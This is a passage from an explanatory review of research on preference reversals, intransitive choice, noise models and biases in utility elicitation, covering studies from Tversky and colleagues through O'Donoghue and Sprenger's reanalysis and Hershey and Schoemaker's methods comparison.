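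2. For C against B, the sum is 0.7 × (−2.5)³ + 0.3 × 4³ = 8.3, so the person chooses C. B usually pays more, but it might pay £4 less.
3. For A against C, the sum is 0.4 × 5³ + 0.6 × (−2)³ = 45.2, so the person chooses A. The chance of an extra £5 outweighs the larger chance of missing out on £2.

The person chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. The same function gives a certainty equivalent of about £6.26 for A and £4.71 for B. Someone who reported both amounts honestly would price A higher but choose B, which is a predicted reversal. With X at £5, Tversky and colleagues would have classified this reversal as intransitive choice.

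The theory also implies that the opposite cycle can't occur with options arranged like these. That cycle would need positive sums for A against B, B against C, and C against A. But in each row of the table, these three comparisons include two smaller steps in one direction and one large step back, and regret aversion gives the large step more weight. The three sums therefore add up to less than zero, so they can't all be positive.

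Tversky and colleagues arranged all the pairs of bets in their 1990 experiment this way, so any number that won the $ bet would also have won the P bet. The experiment was therefore a fair test of whether regret theory could explain their reversals, and the theory seemed to explain few of them.

### Do people's choices really form cycles?

A year later, however, Loomes and colleagues published their experiment without prices, in which most cycles ran in the direction that regret theory predicts. The 200 participants gave 1,000 sets of answers, of which 169 contained the predicted cycle and 35 the opposite one. In the set shown above, 28 of 100 people gave the predicted cycle and 1 gave the opposite.

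These figures are closer to the 1990 results than they first appear. The 10% intransitivity rate is a share of reversals, whereas the 169 cycles are measured as a share of all answers. In the 1990 study of delayed payments, roughly half of all answers were reversals, and 15% of those would be about 7% of all answers. That is still well below the 17% in the 1991 experiment, although Loomes and colleagues had chosen their options so that cycles could occur.

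The 1991 cycles might also come from occasional mistakes. In eight of the ten sets, the most common pattern was to choose B over A, C over B, and C over A, which is a consistent order. Someone with that order would produce the predicted cycle by making one mistake, choosing A over C, but would have to make two mistakes to produce the opposite cycle. Birnbaum and Schmidt therefore argue that an excess of predicted cycles does not prove that anyone has intransitive preferences. They made up a set of answers resembling the 1991 data and showed that transitive preferences could fit it, assuming error rates of 1%, 9% and 31% for the three choices.

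They then asked people to make each choice twice, because a cycle should usually recur if it reflects truly intransitive preferences rather than a mistake. They tested 314 students in California on the set with payoffs of 10, 7.50 and 5, now in dollars. The predicted cycle appeared 25 times in one round and 22 times in the other, and the opposite cycle appeared 20 and 27 times. Only two people gave the predicted cycle in both rounds. Among 103 students in Germany, Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated that 7% had truly intransitive preferences for the same set and 2% for another.

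These results are strong evidence against widespread cycles in those choices, but they don't show that mistakes explain the 1991 results. Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated error rates of 13% to 16% for all three choices in California, far less uneven than the rates they had needed to fit the made-up answers. How the options were displayed may matter more. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt, Loomes and colleagues merged neighboring columns of the payoff table when neither option's payoff changed between them, so the same option could look different in different choices. Someone who gives extra weight to an outcome that appears in two columns could seem to cycle for that reason alone. Birnbaum and Schmidt always showed three columns, and the excess of predicted cycles disappeared.

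Li and Loomes also repeated every question, but with delayed payments, and they found many more cycles than Tversky and colleagues had. They used the payments of 1,600 and 2,500, now in pounds, and analyzed the answers of 102 people. Participants answered each question four times. They chose between the two payments, chose between each payment and each of 11 amounts of immediate cash from £400 to £1,400, and priced each payment. Li and Loomes used the choices involving cash, not the stated prices, to work out how much each payment was worth to each person.

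| Average value in immediate cash | £1,600 in 1.5 years | £2,500 in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out from choices | £879 | £892 |
| Stated as a price | £1,245 | £1,500 |

People overpriced both payments relative to their choices, and overpriced the later one more, as scale compatibility predicts. Based on the stated prices, 47 people made the predicted reversal and one made the opposite reversal. When Li and Loomes used only choices, the numbers were still 38 and 2, or 29 and 1 when they ignored differences in value of £25 or less. Many of these reversals therefore did not depend on pricing.

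The 1990 method of sorting may have hidden cycles like these. Suppose Beth chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but her other choices show that she would exchange the P bet for any sum above $3.20 and the $ bet for any sum above $3.60. Her choices form a cycle at $3.40, because she would take the $ bet over $3.40, $3.40 over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet. She prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5, both too high. But she would take $3.85 over either bet, so under the 1990 method her reversal counts as overpricing of the $ bet alone.

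The problem arises because X has to lie between the two prices, so the test can detect only overpricing of the $ bet and underpricing of the P bet. If people overprice both options, X may be too high to reveal a cycle. In the delayed-payment study, X was at least $1,250, whereas Li and Loomes's participants valued both payments at less than £900 on average when choosing. If the participants in 1990 had similar preferences, many would have taken the cash over either payment whether or not their choices formed a cycle at lower amounts.

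Li and Loomes also note that Tversky and colleagues sorted only some of the reversals, leaving out just under half of those with bets and almost two-thirds of those with delayed payments. The reversals they kept were not a random selection. Li and Loomes confirmed by another method that people overprice options with large payoffs, but the low figures for intransitivity depend on the sorting and are much less secure.

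This criticism doesn't help regret theory much. Regret theory explains cycles by comparing outcomes across states of the world, and a guaranteed payment is the same in every state. Cubitt, Munro and Starmer (2004), in *Testing explanations of preference reversal*, report a pattern of reversals inconsistent with all the best-known explanations from economists and several from psychologists.

### Where people look

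Scale compatibility is a claim about how people use information, so researchers have also tried to observe that process directly. Kim and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 people as each made 100 choices between bets and priced 100 single bets. One randomly drawn decision counted for real money. Each pair of bets appeared twice in the choice task. In 37% of the pairs with matched expected values, participants chose the P bet both times but bid more for the $ bet. The opposite happened in less than 1%.

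The bet on the left of the screen looked the same in both tasks, so Kim and colleagues compared how often people looked at its probability and its amount:

| Task | Average looks at the probability | Average looks at the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Bidding | 6.1 | 6.7 |

The differences are small but in the direction contingent weighting predicts. Earlier researchers had found a similar shift by hiding the information behind boxes that participants opened with a computer mouse. Eye tracking is less intrusive because people can look at the numbers as they normally would.

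Kim and colleagues caution that looking at amounts might cause people to give them more weight, or might only be a sign that they do. People may look longer at a number because they have already decided it matters, or because they need it for a calculation. Looking is also an imprecise measure of weight. When bidding, participants clearly looked more at the amounts, yet the estimated weights were almost equal. Participants who looked more at amounts did not make significantly more reversals, although 24 people are too few to rule out a link.

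Choosing and bidding also differ in format, since choosing involves two bets and a key press, while bidding involves a single bet and a typed number. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) therefore compared two ways of evaluating bets. In Cologne, 30 students stated a selling price for each bet, and 29 others ranked the bets in groups of six, with no mention of a price. Both groups then chose between pairs of the same bets.

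| | Pricing group | Ranking group |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at amounts per look at probabilities, when evaluating | 1.42 | 0.73 |
| Predicted reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| Unpredicted reversals, as a share of $-bet choices | 5.0% | 46.4% |

When choosing, both groups looked more at probabilities. When evaluating, only the pricing group shifted its attention towards amounts, and only that group showed the usual reversals. This is good evidence that asking for a price changes both where people look and how they rank the bets. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the shift in attention as a driver of reversals. However, they varied the question, not where people looked, so asking for a price could have changed attention and rankings separately. People who looked more at a $ bet did tend to overprice it more, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the effect as modest.

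Kim and colleagues suggest a test that would be more direct: making participants look equally at probabilities and amounts. If attention causes reversals, this should make reversals rarer or eliminate them. If people look at amounts only because amounts already matter more to them, it should make little difference.

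## The 2026 reanalysis that allows for noisy answers

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. For prizes in between, the answer varied from one occasion to the next. If answers vary like this, a choice and a price can conflict even though the person's preferences have not changed.

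In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out how much conflict such noise can produce. Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected an error model in 1971, but that model gave everyone the same error rate in a given task. In the new model, people make fewer errors when they like one option much better than the other.

### One value and two kinds of noise

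Take a person who compares a gamble with a sure sum y. The gamble has one fixed certainty equivalent for this person, y*. When choosing, they act as if the gamble were worth y* plus a random error, and take the sure sum if it is at least that much. When valuing the gamble, they state y* plus another random error, and the valuation favors the sure sum if it comes out below y. If F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the two errors, then

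probability of choosing the sure sum = F_c(y − y*)

probability of valuing the gamble below y = F_v(y − y*)

Both errors are symmetric, meaning that being $3 too high is as likely as being $3 too low, but their spreads can differ. Suppose both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in valuations, and the sure sum is $14.

| True value of the gamble | Chooses the sure $14 | Values the gamble below $14 |
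|---|---|---|
| $12 | 69% | 84% |
| $16 | 31% | 16% |

The noisier task always gives a percentage closer to 50. A person who values the gamble at $12 therefore seems more cautious when valuing, and a person who values it at $16 seems more cautious when choosing, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

Researchers have usually tested for stable preferences by checking whether the same share of people favor the safer option in both tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this test is valid if the noise is the same in both tasks. If one task is noisier, and people's values form a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the shares should agree only when the sure sum equals the average value.

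### Which results stable preferences allow

Someone who values the gamble below the sure sum will choose the gamble only if an error raises its apparent value above the sure sum. At least half of all errors leave the choice unchanged, however noisy the task. The same holds for valuations. So in both tasks, people must favor the sure sum at least half the time if they prefer it, and at most half the time if they prefer the gamble.

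A group can break this rule even if every member obeys it. Suppose 65% of the group value the gamble at $16 and 35% value it at $4, with the same noise as before. When the sure sum is $14, 55% choose the sure sum, but only 45% state a value for the gamble below $14. This happens because the 65% prefer the gamble only slightly, so noise often changes their choices, while it rarely changes the choices of the 35%, who strongly prefer the sure sum.

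The gap can be even larger if people differ in how noisy their choices and valuations are. Suppose half the group prefer the sure sum and always choose it, but their valuations are so noisy that they value it above the gamble only half the time. The other half prefer the gamble and always value it above the sure sum, but choose at random. Then 75% of the group choose the sure sum, but only 25% value it above the gamble.

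O'Donoghue and colleagues call the combinations that stable preferences can produce the attainable set. Let c be the share of people who choose the safer option and v the share whose valuations favor it. The set shrinks as the assumptions become stronger:

- If each person's noise is symmetric, c and v can differ by at most 50 percentage points. Three quarters of all conceivable combinations satisfy this.
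- If the noise is also unrelated to people's preferences, the most extreme gaps become impossible. When c is larger than v, v must be at least as large as the smaller of c/2 and 2c − 1. If 75% choose the safer option, for instance, the valuations of at least 37.5% must favor it. The mirror-image rule applies when v is larger. Two thirds of all combinations remain.
- If people's values are also distributed symmetrically around the average, the whole group behaves like one noisy person with the average value. Then c and v must lie on the same side of 50%, which leaves half of all combinations.

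### Where the classic experiments fall

In the classic experiments people priced two gambles, so there was no single valuation to compare with a fixed sure sum. O'Donoghue and colleagues extend the model to this case in an appendix. The difference between the two certainty equivalents replaces y − y*, and the difference between the two pricing errors replaces the valuation noise. The three attainable sets stay the same, with the P bet as the safer option.

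It is therefore possible to place the earlier results in them:

| Experiment | Chose the P bet | Priced the P bet higher | Same side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, Experiment I | 51% | 11.6% | No |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, Experiment II | 53% | 39% | No |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, Experiment III | 57% | 30% | No |
| Las Vegas, favorable bets | 47% | 14% | Yes |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 49% | 26% | Yes |
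| Grether and Plott, real play | 36% | 18% | Yes |

All six results lie within the two wider sets. The three from 1971 lie outside the narrowest one, but Experiment I is outside it by only one percentage point, which sampling error could easily explain with 1,038 answers. Experiment II combines 49 pairs of bets. Some pairs had clear majorities for the P bet and others had clear majorities against it, so the average could fall outside the set even if every pair satisfied the rule.

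However, an attainable result may still be implausible. To produce the figures from Experiment I with noise unrelated to preferences, almost everyone who preferred the $ bet would have had to choose nearly at random. Even if 11.6% of the answers came from people who always chose the P bet and always priced it higher, the remaining choices would all come from people who preferred the $ bet, and these people would still have had to choose the P bet about 45% of the time. Yet participants reported moderate to strong preferences. The attainable sets do not account for these ratings or for who gave which answers.

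### Testing 747 experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied their tests to two datasets. The first contains 323 experiments from earlier research. Of these, 314 are preference reversal experiments, and the other nine compare a single choice with the same choice in a price list. The second contains 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, who had collected both choices and valuations from the same people for other purposes.

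By the usual standard, inconsistency was common. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. The difference between the two shares was statistically significant, in one direction or the other, in 67% and 55% of them. The new tests gave very different results:

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Outside the set: earlier | Outside the set: newer | Significantly outside: earlier | Significantly outside: newer |
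|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Also unrelated to preferences | 16% | 4% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Also symmetric preferences | 45% | 23% | 20% | 12% |

O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that even under the strongest assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. This is weaker support for stability than it may seem, because the narrowest set covers half of all combinations. A random result would fall outside it 50% of the time, and the earlier experiments' results fell outside it 45% of the time. Many of those results were not significantly outside because the experiments were small, averaging about 100 people each.

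The rejections are also too frequent to all be false alarms. If every experiment met the assumptions, the test should wrongly reject at most about 5% of them, but it rejected 20% and 12%. Some experiments must therefore violate stable preferences or one of the other assumptions, though the test can't show which. Under the weakest assumptions, the rejections are rare enough to be chance, but those assumptions rule out very little.

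### Why richer data reject stability

An experimenter cannot use a single pair of shares to tell noise from a change in preferences, but can learn more by varying the sure sum. Suppose the gamble is worth $12 to one person in both tasks, while for another person it is worth $12 in the valuation task but only $10 in the choice task. The noise is the same as before.

| Sure sum | Values the gamble below it (both people) | Chooses it: stable person | Chooses it: unstable person |
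|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| $14 | 84% | 69% | 84% |

At $14, the usual test would count the person with stable preferences as inconsistent and the person with unstable preferences as perfectly consistent. The other rows show that both classifications are wrong. If preferences are stable, choices and valuations must reach 50% at the same sum, however much symmetric noise there is.

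The newer data allow this kind of comparison in 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and four or six versions of the matching choice. On average, 815 people answered each grouping. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed and estimated the average value separately for choices and valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of groupings with one estimation method and 82% with another. Under this analysis, most groupings were inconsistent with stable preferences, though the same data had earlier seemed largely consistent with them.

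The reanalysis also covers people whose own valuation was very close to the value used in their choice task. If valuations contained no error, these people would be indifferent and choose each option half the time. But an unusually low valuation is partly the result of a downward error, so the gamble is probably worth more to the person than they stated, and they should choose the safer option less than half the time. In 1,748 such cases, people instead chose it 55% of the time. When valuations were unusually high, people chose the safer option more than half the time (63%), as the model predicts.

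Neither choices nor valuations were consistently more cautious. Choices were more cautious in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. The direction of the difference depended more on the type of problem. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome gamble, and valuations tended to be more cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. When people compared two gambles with two outcomes each, neither tended to be more cautious.

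These results depend on the assumption of normality, but the valuations were skewed, with a median $2.77 above the mean in the units of the analysis. The results also provide little evidence about the direction of the classic reversal. In most of the 84 groupings, people filled in a missing prize that would make two options equally good. They stated the certainty equivalent of a gamble in only five groupings and never priced both gambles in a pair. The lack of a common direction in these tasks therefore does not rule out a tendency to overprice $ bets.

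### Asking the same people many times

Loomes and Pogrebna tested the effect of noise more directly by repeating the questions. In their second experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick considered a P bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $ bet with a 25% chance of £50. They chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and each of eight sure sums, from £4 to £11, four times. Someone who always chose a bet over a sure £7 but never over a sure £8 would value it at about £7.50.

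Participants also valued each bet directly four times by moving a slider that started at zero. The BDM procedure rewarded accurate answers, and the instructions did not mention buying or selling. Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of the four valuations, which should remove much of the noise.

| | Values inferred from choices | Direct valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
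| Average value of the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People with a predicted reversal | 12 | 117 |
| People with an unpredicted reversal | 1 | 1 |

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from people's choices, 7% of people showed preference reversals, compared with 64% of the same people when they stated their values directly, despite the repetition.

Symmetric noise cannot explain this. In all, 127 people chose the P bet all eight times. Someone who really preferred the $ bet would choose the P bet at most half the time, so if the choices were independent, the chance of choosing it all eight times would be at most 1 in 256. Nearly all of the 127 must therefore have preferred the P bet when choosing. With stable preferences and symmetric noise, at least half of them should have valued it at least as highly as the $ bet, but only 25 did.

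The group totals lead to the same conclusion. Participants chose the P bet 80% of the time, but only 14% of them gave it the higher median valuation. This 66-point gap exceeds the 50 points that even the widest attainable set allows.

Eighty-five people chose the P bet every time but valued the $ bet above £12, the most the P bet could pay. Loomes and Pogrebna note that a noise model by Pavlo Blavatskyy (2009) can produce some reversals this extreme, but not with these bets.

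The valuations were also too orderly to be mostly noise. People who put a high value on this $ bet also tended to put a high value on another $ bet, with a rank correlation of .92. But the correlation between people's direct valuations of the $ bet and the values inferred from their choices was only .17. People seem to have had one consistent way of valuing bets and another, fairly consistent way of choosing between them.

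Noise may do more to explain cycles in choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt had already shown that mistakes can produce an excess of predicted cycles, and Loomes and Pogrebna add a case in which choices involving the $ bet are more variable. They imagine 100 people who choose each bet half the time and, on average, find both bets as good as the same sure sum. When offered a somewhat larger sum, these people still take the $ bet 27% of the time but the P bet only 7%. The predicted cycle, in which they take the $ bet over the sum, the sum over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet, has a probability of .27 × .93 × .5, or about 13%. The opposite cycle has a probability of .07 × .73 × .5, or about 3%.

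Collins and James concluded in 2015 that noise and response mode can also work together. Noise accounts for some of the variation in people's answers, and the response mode shifts those answers in a particular direction.

### Uncertainty that favors one bet

Errors need not be symmetric. In 1986, MacCrimmon and Smith suggested that people who are unsure of a bet's value may state any price that is not obviously wrong. In the Warwick experiment, that could be anything up to £12 for the P bet and up to £50 for the $ bet. People have much more room to overprice the $ bet, so uncertainty alone could produce the usual reversals.

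Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a more precise theory of when people are unsure. In their model, two options x and y are easier to compare when this ratio is larger:

|EU(x) − EU(y)| / d(x, y)

The numerator is the difference in expected utility. The denominator measures how different the payoffs are. It is the average gap in utility between the two options' outcomes when they are ordered from worst to best and matched by rank. The ratio is at its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other at every rank, because there is no trade-off between them.

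Two of their bets show how this works. The P bet gives a 94% chance of $4.75, and the $ bet a 19% chance of $23.50. If utility is proportional to money, both are worth about $4.47, which is $1.47 more than a sure $3. But their payoffs differ from $3 by very different amounts:

- For the P bet, d = 0.94 × 1.75 + 0.06 × 3 = 1.83, so the ratio is 0.80.
- For the $ bet, d = 0.19 × 20.50 + 0.81 × 3 = 6.33, so the ratio is 0.23.

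The $ bet is therefore much harder to compare with money. Shubatt and Yang model a person who values a bet by comparing it with a list of prices. If the person cannot tell where the bet belongs, they place it near the middle of the list. The middle price is $11.75 for the $ bet, far above its expected value, and about $2.38 for the P bet, below its expected value. A person with stable preferences can therefore choose the P bet but price the $ bet higher.

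The model also implies that a different unit should reverse the distortion. Suppose people state a probability equivalent for each bet, which is the chance of winning $24 that they find equally good. The $ bet is then easy to value, since a 19% chance of $23.50 is almost the same as a 19% chance of $24. The P bet is harder to value, and the middle of its range is 47%, far above the roughly 19% that would match its expected value.

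Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, who made 16 choices between low-risk and high-risk bets and valued 12 bets using price lists. In direct choices, well over half favored the low-risk bets. People who stated certainty equivalents valued the high-risk bets more on average, which is the usual reversal. Those who stated probability equivalents valued the low-risk bets more on average, consistent with the choices. Changing the unit removed the reversal in the group averages, though not necessarily for every individual. A similar experiment with delayed payments gave the same result when people stated a length of time instead of a sum of money.

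The medians showed almost the same pattern as the averages. This is further evidence against Blavatskyy's model, in which the bet most people choose should also have the higher median valuation. Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower an answer should not make the order of two bets depend on the unit.

It is less certain that the pull towards the middle is the cause, because scale compatibility predicts the same change in the order of the bets. Shubatt and Yang have some separate evidence for their explanation. When answering in money, participants were less certain about their values for the high-risk bets than for the low-risk bets, and the opposite was true when they answered in probabilities. Participants who were less certain about their money values also reversed more often, but with bets this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .065).

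The Warwick results only partly fit the model. A pull towards the middle of the range from nothing to £50 would raise valuations of the $ bet, as happened. The middle of the P bet's range was £6, so the same pull should have lowered its valuations below the £8.18 inferred from choices. Instead, people valued it at £8.87 on average. Anchoring on the prize could explain both results. But in a simple version, where each person consistently reduces every prize by too little, people who overprice one kind of bet would also overprice the other. The rank correlation between valuations of the P bet and the $ bet was only .28, and Loomes and Pogrebna offer no model that explains all these patterns.

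## Two ways of measuring one utility function

A preference reversal concerns the order of two gambles, but decision analysts often need a person's whole utility curve. To advise a patient about surgery or a client about an investment, they try to measure this curve and then work out which option has the highest expected utility. In the two most common methods, analysts look for a gamble and a sure sum that the person finds equally good. With one, they fix the gamble and ask for the sum, and with the other, they fix the sum and ask for the chance of winning. If people obey expected utility theory, both methods give the same curve.

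### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

Suppose an analyst wants to know someone's utility for sums between nothing and $100. The analyst first sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The certainty-equivalent method then runs as follows:

1. Ask which sure sum is exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of .5, so if the person says $40, then u(40) = .5.
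2. Ask which sure sum is as good as an even chance of $40 or nothing. That sum has a utility of .25.
3. Ask which sure sum is as good as an even chance of $100 or $40. That sum has a utility of .75.
4. Keep halving the intervals until there are enough points to draw the curve.

The probability-equivalent method starts from the sum:

1. Pick a sum, such as $40.
2. Vary the chance of winning $100 until the person finds the gamble exactly as good as the $40. That chance is the utility of $40.
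3. Repeat with other sums.

Suppose the person who valued an even chance of $100 at $40 now says that a sure $40 is as good as a 60% chance of $100. This method gives u(40) = .6, whereas the first gave .5. The analyst might fill in the rest of each curve by fitting the formula u(x) = (x/100)^a, where a smaller exponent a means a more sharply bent curve and more aversion to risk.

| Method | u(40) | a | Value of a 25% chance of $100 |
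|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | .5 | .76 | $16 |
| Probability equivalent | .6 | .56 | $8 |

If someone offers this person $12 for their 25% chance of $100, an analyst using the first curve will advise them to refuse, and an analyst using the second will advise them to sell.

The person has said that $40 is exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100, and also exactly as good as a 60% chance of $100. No utility function of any shape can fit both answers if the person prefers better odds.

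### Asking the same question backwards

Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982) found that people generally seem more willing to take risks when they state certainty equivalents than when they state probability equivalents. They listed this as one of five reasons it is difficult to speak of "the" utility function of a person.

In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) tested whether people's answers under the two methods were consistent. Some participants first stated the certainty equivalent of a gamble. Later they saw that sum again and stated the chance of winning that would make the gamble equally good. A consistent person should give the gamble's original chance of winning. Other participants stated a probability first and then a sum.

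Both answers describe the same point of indifference, so the test does not depend on expected utility theory. Someone who distorts probabilities, as rank-dependent utility allows, should still give consistent answers if they distort them the same way both times. Hershey and Schoemaker found serious inconsistencies in all four of their experiments. The size of the inconsistencies depended strongly on the person's initial attitude to risk and on whether the gamble involved gains or losses.

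Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, ran a similar test for real money in villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first valued an even chance of 450 rupees, about two days' wages for a male farm laborer. Their average certainty equivalent was 215 rupees, close to the expected value of 225. They were then offered a sure sum based on their own answer, and on average they wanted a 62% chance of 450 rupees to match it, instead of 50%. The sure sum was the first one on the list that the person had preferred to the gamble, so it was slightly higher than their certainty equivalent. A consistent person would therefore have answered a little above 50%, so the real gap is somewhat smaller than 12 points.

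Careless answers can produce a gap like this, depending on the list of options. In another of Vieider's tasks, participants chose between a sure 150 rupees and various chances of 450. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would need a 33% chance to give up the sure amount. Someone who switched at a random point on a list running from 10% to 100% would switch at 55% on average, and so would look very cautious. The villagers averaged 53%. Vieider then offered each person roughly the gamble they had just accepted in place of 150 rupees, and they valued it at 236 rupees on average. Noise could explain much of this result, but not the result with the even chance, where random switching would pull answers towards 50% and hide the gap. Hershey and Schoemaker also found that random error can bias measured utilities, though not in the pattern they had observed.

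### The sure sum as a reference point

Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that the two questions lead people to think about the gamble differently. In a probability-equivalent question, the sums of money are fixed and only the chance of winning varies. Some people may then take the sure sum as their starting point and see the gamble's outcomes as gains or losses. If the sure sum is $40 and the gamble pays $100 or nothing, they see a chance to gain $60 and a risk of losing $40. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so they demand better odds.

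This can account for the answers in the example. Suppose the person's true curve is the first one, with a = .76, and that a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. If they treat $40 as their starting point, the chance π that they find just acceptable satisfies

π·u(60) = 2·(1 − π)·u(40)

On this curve u(60) is .68 and u(40) is .5, so π is about .6. Without the extra weight on losses, the change of starting point would lower π to .42.

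*An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2015) provides more direct evidence that reference points matter. In two experiments, people's attitudes to risk changed when the reference point changed from a sure amount to a gamble. A certainty-equivalent question keeps the gamble fixed, so people may take the gamble as their reference point instead.

A shift of this kind may not be large enough to explain the villagers' answers. Vieider cites an estimate that about 31% of people adopt the sure sum as a reference point. If losses count double and utility is otherwise proportional to money, a villager whose reference point was a sure 215 rupees would want a 65% chance of 450 rupees in exchange. If 31% gave that answer and the rest said 50%, the average would be 55%, well short of the observed 62%. Either more people shifted their reference point or something else also raised their answers. Hershey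 and Schoemaker considered anchoring, regret, strategic answers and other explanations, and concluded that none of them alone could explain their results.

The gap also varies with probability because higher probabilities move measured risk aversion in opposite directions under the two methods, according to *The influence of probabilities on the response mode bias in utility elicitation* (2010). With losses, people who stated certainty equivalents became more willing to take risks when the probability was high, while people who stated probability equivalents tended to be cautious. With gains, both tendencies reversed. A single correction therefore cannot convert one method's answers into the other's.

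### A pattern that appears in prices but not in choices

Response modes can also change which theory of risk seems right. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Its best-known prediction is a fourfold pattern in which people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and avoid risk when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss.

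*The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, 2010) tested this with chances of 10%, 40% and 80% of winning or losing $20. Under the BDM procedure, participants stated the most they would pay to play each favorable gamble or to avoid each unfavorable one. In a separate task, they chose between each gamble and its expected value. The table shows how many of the 32 people who did the pricing task first behaved as prospect theory predicts.

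| Gamble | Predicted attitude | As predicted in prices | As predicted in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $20 | Seeks risk | 47% | 50% |
| 80% chance of winning $20 | Avoids risk | 88% | 41% |
| 10% chance of losing $20 | Avoids risk | 69% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing $20 | Seeks risk | 81% | 28% |

Of the 32, 10 showed the complete fourfold pattern in their prices. Among 64 others who began with the choice task, only 4 showed it in their choices, the number expected if everyone had chosen at random. At the end, participants laid out all twelve of their answers side by side and could change any of them, but the difference between prices and choices remained.

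Part of the difference for favorable gambles might be legitimate, because the prices were buying bids, which need not agree with choices. The pattern also vanished for unfavorable gambles, where this explanation does not apply because both tasks compare a certain loss with a risky one.

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people may price a gamble by starting about halfway between its best and worst outcomes and moving a little towards the likelier one. The prices are consistent with this rule. When the chance of winning $20 rose from 10% to 80%, the expected value rose by $14, but the average price rose by only $7.30, from $4.90 to $12.20. Such a rule makes long shots look overpriced and near-certainties underpriced, even if people don't distort the probabilities. The pull towards the middle of a price list that Shubatt and Yang describe would have the same effect.

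The choices show that a researcher who fits prospect theory to prices may be measuring a pricing habit that has little influence on choices. They do not prove that people are indifferent to risk. A choice between a gamble and its exact expected value shows only whether a person values the gamble at more or less than that amount, and a mixture of cautious and adventurous people would also split evenly.

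### Four methods and four theories

When two studies disagree about how averse to risk people are, the researchers may have assumed different theories or used different methods. Zhou and Hey, in *Context Matters*, compared the two sources of disagreement. Their 96 participants answered four sets of questions:

- 80 separate choices between two gambles.
- 48 price lists, each with ten choices in order, in which participants picked the point where they would switch.
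- 54 valuations, using a version of the BDM procedure in which participants moved a slider to select the combination of gamble and random payment they liked best.
- 81 allocations, in which they divided tokens between two possible events before learning which would occur.

Zhou and Hey fitted four models to each person's answers to each set. Two were versions of expected utility theory and two of rank-dependent utility, with different formulas for the utility curve. They dropped 20 people for whom they could not reliably fit all four models.

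When only the model changed, the same people still looked more cautious, and the correlations between the two sets of risk-aversion estimates ranged from .70 to .98. Changing only the method gave correlations from about zero to .59. The methods also differed in how cautious they made a typical person look. The table uses the expected utility model in which u(x) is proportional to x^(1 − r), so r corresponds to 1 − a in the earlier example. The last column gives what the median r would imply for a 25% chance of $100.

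| Method | Median r | Implied value of a 25% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists | .17 | $19 |
| Valuations | .33 | $13 |
| Separate choices | .54 | $5 |
| Allocations | 1.05 | $0 |

The last value is zero because this formula makes the utility of ending up with nothing infinitely low when r is 1 or more. No prize could compensate for even a small risk of it. Hardly anyone would refuse to pay a cent for a 25% chance of $100, so the curve inferred from allocations cannot describe how people behave in other tasks.

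Separate choices and price lists both consist of choices between two options, but with this model their estimates correlated at only .04, so the difference between choosing and pricing does not fully explain why methods disagree. Price-list estimates correlated more strongly with those from valuations (.51), perhaps because looking for a switch point is much like naming a price.

Noise lowers correlations, and Zhou and Hey had to make different assumptions about errors for each method. They acknowledge that other assumptions might bring the estimates closer together. But when they refitted the allocation data with a different error model, the new estimates of risk aversion correlated at .93 and .99 with the old ones. They recommend measuring risk aversion within the decision problem a researcher wants to explain, since an estimate from a different problem may not apply.

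### The tradeoff method

If sure sums cause trouble, an analyst could compare gambles only with other gambles. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, proposed a method of this kind, partly because utility curves from the standard methods depend on the probabilities in the questions. Vieider tried two such comparisons in Karnataka, with u(0) = 0 and u(450) = 1:

- One asked which chance of 450 rupees matches an even chance of 150 or nothing. If the answer is p, then u(150) = 2p. The average utility was .71.
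- The other asked which chance of 450 rupees matches an even chance of 450 or 150. If the answer is p, then u(150) = 2p − 1. The average utility was .33.

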